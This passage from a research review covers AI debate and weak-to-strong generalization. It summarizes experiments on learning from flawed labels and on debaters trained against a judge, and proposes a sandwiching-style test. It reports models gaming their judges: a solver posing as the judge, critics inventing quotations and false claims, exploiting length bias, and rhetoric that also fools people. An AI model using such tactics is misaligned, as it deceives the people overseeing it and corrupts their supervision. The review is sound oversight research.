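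One could also train without the hard cases, where mistakes are most common. The same researchers trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct labels. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success by training a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was right. They trained the network on questions with known answers, then applied it to new questions and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. The table shows the accuracy of one student, Qwen3-14B, with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as its teacher.

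| Model and training | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student, untrained | 79.4% | 0.0% |
| Student, unfiltered labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student, trusted labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Student, correct labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

On chess, the trusted labels worked better than the official solutions. The network had favored easier puzzles, which explained some of the gains for smaller students but not for this one. Some of the teacher's moves that had been counted as mistakes were better than the official answers, but replacing them with the official answers lowered this student's accuracy only slightly.

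The general knowledge results show that the gap recovered can overstate how much a student learns from the labels. The unfiltered labels appear to close 97% of the gap between teacher and ceiling, but the untrained student had already closed 78% of it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student, which gives 87% for the unfiltered labels and 101% for the trusted ones.

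The method needs questions with known answers to train the small network, though these can be easier than the new questions. It works less well when the format of the task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Nobody can read a human judge's internal activity in this way, so the equivalent for debates might be a record of how long each judge took and which claims they checked.

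*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) lets the student replace some of the teacher's labels instead of filtering them. A classifier predicts whether the student can already answer a question correctly. If the prediction is yes, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With a teacher of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, this method raised the share of the gap recovered from 45% to 71% on science questions, and from 18% to 41% on yes-or-no questions about a text.

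The classifier, trained on one set of science questions, predicted well which questions in another set the student could answer, scoring 89 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On mathematical word problems, it scored only 48. A judge that used this method on hard debates could therefore replace human verdicts with its own in debates that the classifier wrongly predicted it could judge.

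### Choosing whose verdicts to learn from

A dataset builder also has to choose among people. The most accurate judges seem the obvious choice, but Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that they need not be the best teachers. In their analysis, part of a teacher's error follows patterns that the student can represent, and the student inherits that part. Training filters out the rest. For the main type of student they consider,

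student's error = error with correct labels + inherited part of the teacher's error.

In their example, teachers with an average squared error of 5 produce students with an error of either 3 or 6. These figures could arise if the teacher's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error would then be 3 if it inherited the small part and 6 if it inherited the large part.

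By the same reasoning, a debate judge who is right 80% of the time but makes careless slips could be a better teacher than one who is right 85% of the time but always falls for the same trick. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had a strong structure.

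Unlabeled data cannot show which teacher is better. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same teacher labels and student predictions but different correct answers, so the best choice of teacher is reversed. A limited number of correct labels can identify the better teacher. The paper's results cover only simple linear students and simulated data, so they don't show how often the most accurate human judges would be the wrong choice of teacher.

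### Using debate to improve the teacher

The studies so far take the teacher's ability as given. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li used the strong model to improve the teacher's labels before training the student on them. They had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debate for three turns whether an answer was correct. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher to judge the answer with the transcript as input, using correct answers as labels. They trained four such teachers, each on different debates, and used the average of their judgments as the label for training the 14-billion-parameter student.

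The table shows accuracy, with the gap recovered in parentheses.

| Task | Teacher without debate | Student, ordinary labels | Student, debate-assisted labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% (44%) | 92.6% (76%) | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% (51%) | 88.7% (69%) | 89.9% |
| Commonsense reading questions | 87.5% | 88.2% (30%) | 88.8% (57%) | 89.8% |
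| Human preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% (35%) | 50.2% (70%) | 50.8% |

The percentages in parentheses look impressive partly because the gaps are small. On human preferences, the most relevant task for an imitator, the 70% represents 1.4 points of accuracy, and even the ceiling model did little better than guessing.

The gains also came largely from using several different debates. On science questions, using a single teacher with one debate per question recovered only 50% of the gap. Four teachers sharing the same debates recovered 53%, and four with separate debates recovered 76%. Consultancy recovered 44%, no better than ordinary labels. Longer debates did not help, apparently because the debaters had trouble following long transcripts.

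These results suggest building a dataset of human verdicts by holding several debates on each question, having a different person judge each debate, and averaging the verdicts. This would reduce mistakes caused by one badly argued debate. But the teachers here learned from an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that people's own systematic mistakes would average out.

### When correcting the teacher is a failure

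In all these methods, a student succeeds when it corrects its teacher, but if the aim is to predict what people say, every correction is an error. A student that is right 72% of the time must disagree with a teacher that is right 60% of the time on at least 12% of cases. In the best results with the confidence loss, students matched the correct answers more often than their training labels. A model that did this with human verdicts would be poor at predicting them, though it could still be a useful judge.

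Matching the careful verdict lies between these two aims. The model would correct the mistakes that people would correct themselves given enough time and help, and keep the rest. The table shows how this works for a model trained on quick verdicts.

| Mistake in the quick verdicts | Likely effect of training | If the target is the careful verdict | If the target is the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip that careful people avoid | Model corrects it | Success | Success |
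| Pattern caused by haste | Model copies it | Failure | Failure |
| Pattern that careful people share | Model copies it | Success | Failure |

Methods that rely on the student's own knowledge could fix the second row, but they could also change the third, so that the model gives the right answer where careful people would not.

Accuracy alone can't show which mistakes a model has corrected. Suppose people's quick verdicts are right on 60 of 100 hard debates, and their careful verdicts correct 15 of the mistakes without adding new ones, which makes them right on 75. A student model could also reach 75 by correcting 15 other mistakes, using facts it remembers that neither debater mentioned. It would be as accurate as the careful verdicts but would agree with them on only 70 debates. A model that copied the quick verdicts would agree with the careful ones on 85.

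The student's corrections in this example are real improvements, but without an answer key, nobody could distinguish them from confident mistakes. Careful human verdicts are a more modest target, but researchers can check them by giving people more time.

Measuring the gap by agreement with careful verdicts, as suggested for easy-to-hard studies, would work here too. Suppose quick verdicts match careful ones on 85% of debates, a student trained on quick verdicts matches the careful ones on 90%, and a model trained on careful verdicts matches them on 95%. The student has then recovered half the gap. None of these weak-to-strong studies measured the gap this way.

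One result from Burns and colleagues suggests how to use a limited supply of careful verdicts. On several language tasks, a simple classifier that read the large model's internal activity was right 72% of the time when trained on correct answers. When the researchers first trained the whole model on the small teacher's flawed labels, the same kind of classifier, again trained on correct answers, reached 78%. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activity. With debates, one could train a model on many quick verdicts, then use the careful ones only to train a simple classifier.

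## Debaters trained against the judge, and checks with fresh human verdicts

A judge that does well on hard debates may still fail once developers train debaters against it. The debates become harder, and they also contain more and more arguments the judge gets wrong, because training rewards any speech that wins.

Suppose each dishonest speech has an independent 5% chance of fooling the judge. A debater that tries eight speeches on a question has a 34% chance of finding at least one that works, and a debater that tries 64 has a 96% chance. The judge would still reject 95% of dishonest speeches picked at random, so its score on debates collected before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their results. Their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the experiment measured how judges do on average, and judges might do worse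 against claims chosen to exploit them.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent can protect the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed throughout. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy and soon surpassed it, as future AI systems might surpass the people supervising them.

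In the baseline, the model acted only as a solver, which wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Another run rewarded the solver for correct answers, to show roughly how much the model could learn from a perfect judge. In the other runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

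They tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct answers and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80%, and its MCC is 0.40. If the solver learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 74 of the correct answers and 23 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.17 because it can now barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

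Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

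With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The run rewarded for correct answers peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the performance gap, measured here from the single-player baseline:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45.

That 45% amounts to only two percentage points of accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Slower training may partly explain why it lasted, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

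### Critics that exploit the judge

These results depended on a limit on the length of the critic's speeches. In preliminary runs without one, the speeches grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge, like many reward models, favored longer text. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the study that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

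Even with the limit, critics wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its catastrophic flaws. The team can tolerate some of this because it discards the critic after training and keeps only the solver's first answer. The team compares the ideal critic to a defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But if a critic can win with these tactics, the solver has less to gain from being right.

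The judge was easier to mislead after the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. Critics then swayed it by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought the weaker judge's accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. A reply had given no advantage with the stronger judge.

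In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded critics for helping the judge reach the correct verdict on solutions from a fixed solver. Progress was slow. The same model learned to classify solutions fairly well when it was rewarded only for its own classifications, so the critic's ability was probably not the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

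Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited a weaker AI judge with spurious objections. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them, so Kenton and colleagues think the team had to restrict the model's reasoning.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, so better answers don't prove that the judge is still reliable. Suppose harsh critics reduce the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts from 90% to 30%, and the share of wrong ones from 50% to 10%. If 75% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 80% to 45%. But a correct solution is now three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the solver still has a reason to get the answer right.

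### The judge's ability and its lead over the solver

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) studied what determines how quickly and how badly it develops during training. The deciding factor could be the gap between the judge's ability and the solver's, or the judge's ability alone. Wang paired two very small solvers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with eight judges in 12 combinations. The solvers worked on grade-school word problems, without a critic.

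The main measure was roughly the share of wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at the start but came to accept. This share leveled off at about 40% with the best judge and exceeded 95% with the worst. The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, the lower this share ended up (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap was only −0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

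In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its solver failed after about 26 training steps, while the other lasted about 90. The judge that failed sooner was the weaker judge, but its solver was weaker still. This counts against the idea that the gap between judge and solver determines how soon the judge fails, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it could solve the problems about as well as the solver could. The study therefore hardly tested the situation debate is meant for, in which the judge is clearly less capable.

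If the judge's ability matters most, developers could keep a judge useful by improving it, even as the debaters' lead over it grows. Size alone predicts that ability poorly. With the same solver, the share leveled off at 37%, 67% and 85% for judges from three different developers, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Many of the answers that fooled Wang's judges were ordinary solutions with a mistake. One had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31, and the best judge accepted it. A critic could have corrected the total to 41 in one line.

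The judges in these experiments were all prompted general models. Nobody had trained them on human verdicts or shown that they judged as people do. The results show how readily training against a fixed judge finds its errors, but not which errors a judge trained to imitate human verdicts would make. Such a judge might learn from people to ignore capital letters, but also to trust an argument that appeals to a common false intuition. Arnesen and colleagues did train their judge on human verdicts, but they did not have people judge their trained debaters' debates.

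### Asking people again

Kenton and colleagues suggest in their post that strong optimization against any fixed judge will find its flaws unless something prevents it. Developers can add an opponent. They can also keep retraining the imitator with human verdicts on the newest debates, as the 2023 training plan proposes.

Some of the debates that people judge should be chosen at random, because nobody can estimate how often the imitator now disagrees with people without a random sample. A random sample of 100 debates will almost certainly include a new trick that appears in 5% of debates, but it has a 37% chance of missing one that appears in 1%. People can spend the rest of their time on debates where the imitator is most likely to be wrong, such as those where separately trained imitators disagree or where the imitator has become much more confident since the last round.

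Models tend to reuse tricks that work, which makes the tricks easier to catch. The solver that posed as the judge did so in most of its solutions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same exploitable errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

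Retraining should mix the new verdicts with old ones, so that the imitator does not get worse at ordinary debates. Developers should keep some of the new verdicts out of training to check whether the update worked. They may need to restart from a version of the debaters saved before the debaters learned the trick, because both sides could otherwise keep using it. Training will then push the debaters toward other weaknesses in the imitator, so the cycle has to repeat. If people judge 200 debates in each round and spend half an hour on each, ten rounds take 1,000 hours.

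Kenton and colleagues think that as models improve, debate is more likely to keep working than updating a reward model during training, because debate uses the stronger model to help the judge. But developers could do both, and a good critic should also help the people who give the fresh verdicts. The team expects people to design the rules of debate and audit the results instead of judging outputs directly.

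### When people fall for the same argument

Fresh verdicts improve the imitator's accuracy only where people judge better than it does. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway people even when an opponent could reply. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to focus the judge's attention on an early claim.

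Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the debates were unusual, but they resemble what training against an AI judge might produce. The result shows that arguments selected to fool models can also fool people.

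People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because there were only four stories and the truthful side spoke first in every version of two of them. Those two may have been easier to judge.

Suppose careful people fall for a trick 70% of the time and a judge trained to imitate them falls for it 50% of the time. Retraining the judge on people's verdicts would teach it to fall for the trick more often, and an audit would show that it agreed with people more. Developers could detect this problem by having debaters argue some questions with known answers and checking whether people's verdicts are correct. This works only if people make similar mistakes on the questions nobody can check.

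People may also judge better with help. Participants who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among those who explained their verdict, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Both differences might arise because some participants read more attentively, so these figures do not show that instructions would help. But the whole task took only about 15 minutes, and people with more time and a checklist might resist some of the rhetoric.

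### Doubtful verdicts

A judge could avoid some mistakes by declining to decide. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, discarding people's less confident verdicts raised accuracy. A judge trained to imitate human verdicts could similarly pass doubtful debates to people. Its training data should then distinguish "I can't tell" from a verdict of 50%, because more time might help a person who can't follow the arguments but may not help one who understands both and finds them equally strong.

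Undecided debates can give debaters a reason to confuse the judge. If each side receives half a point, a debater with a 20% chance of winning does better by confusing the judge. Discarding the debate also helps the losing side, because it escapes a loss. Counting an undecided debate as a loss for the solver would remove the solver's incentive to cause confusion, but it would give the critic one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

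Abstaining also doesn't help when the judge is confident and wrong. Those mistakes earn a dishonest debater the most reward, so training favors arguments that cause them. Even among the most confident human verdicts in Carro's experiment, about a quarter were wrong.

### A direct test

Researchers could test whether an imitator generalizes from easy debates to hard ones by training it only on verdicts from easy debates. They would then give people ample time and help to judge hard debates on questions whose answers experts know, and compare the imitator's verdicts on the same debates with these people's verdicts and the experts' answers.

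This design builds on sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 as a way to test how well people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts check the result only once the participants are satisfied with it. If the experts find failures, the researchers change the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, since no expert will be able to check systems that outperform everyone.

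In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice. Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced experts. The tasks were specialist exam questions and questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Participants using the model were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than without it. These figures exclude one of the five participants on each task, who scored too high without the model to count as a non-expert.

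*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) gives the usual measure of success as the gap between a model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision. In the test of an imitator, the people judging debates are the non-experts. We can compare their verdicts with the experts' answers to see whether debate helps them enough, and with the imitator's verdicts to see whether it predicts what careful people conclude.

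Researchers should report agreement separately for debates that people judged correctly and incorrectly, because an imitator that disagrees with people can be right only in the second group. They should also take half of the hard debates from debaters trained against the imitator, because ordinary debaters may never find its weaknesses.

### What the test would cost

If the imitator agrees with careful verdicts on 80% of 400 debates, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about plus or minus 4 points. With three people spending half an hour on each debate, the verdicts would take

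400 × 3 × 0.5 = 600 hours.

At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, this comes to $10,800. Trained judges would cost more, but even at five times that rate the total would be $54,000. The test would also need verdicts on easy debates to train the imitator, and experts to write and check questions.

Cutting the margin to 2 points would take 1,600 debates and 2,400 hours. Splitting the original 400 equally between ordinary and trained debaters widens the margin for each group to about 5.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in agreement but could miss a small one.

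Even a perfect imitator would not reach 100% agreement. Suppose each judge has an independent 85% chance of giving the verdict that most careful people would give. The majority of three judges then gives that verdict 94% of the time, so an imitator that always predicts the careful verdict could expect to score at most 94%. Three other people could also spend three minutes each on every debate, which would take another 60 hours in total. Their quick verdicts would help show whether the imitator has learned to predict the verdicts of people in a hurry.

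No published study appears to include this test, though several include parts of it. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge on human verdicts but scored it only against correct answers. Carro and colleagues collected verdicts from people and models but did not train the models on the people's verdicts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* prompted models to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs would, rather than training them on human verdicts. After a debate, these models were right 78.5% of the time and people 70.1%.
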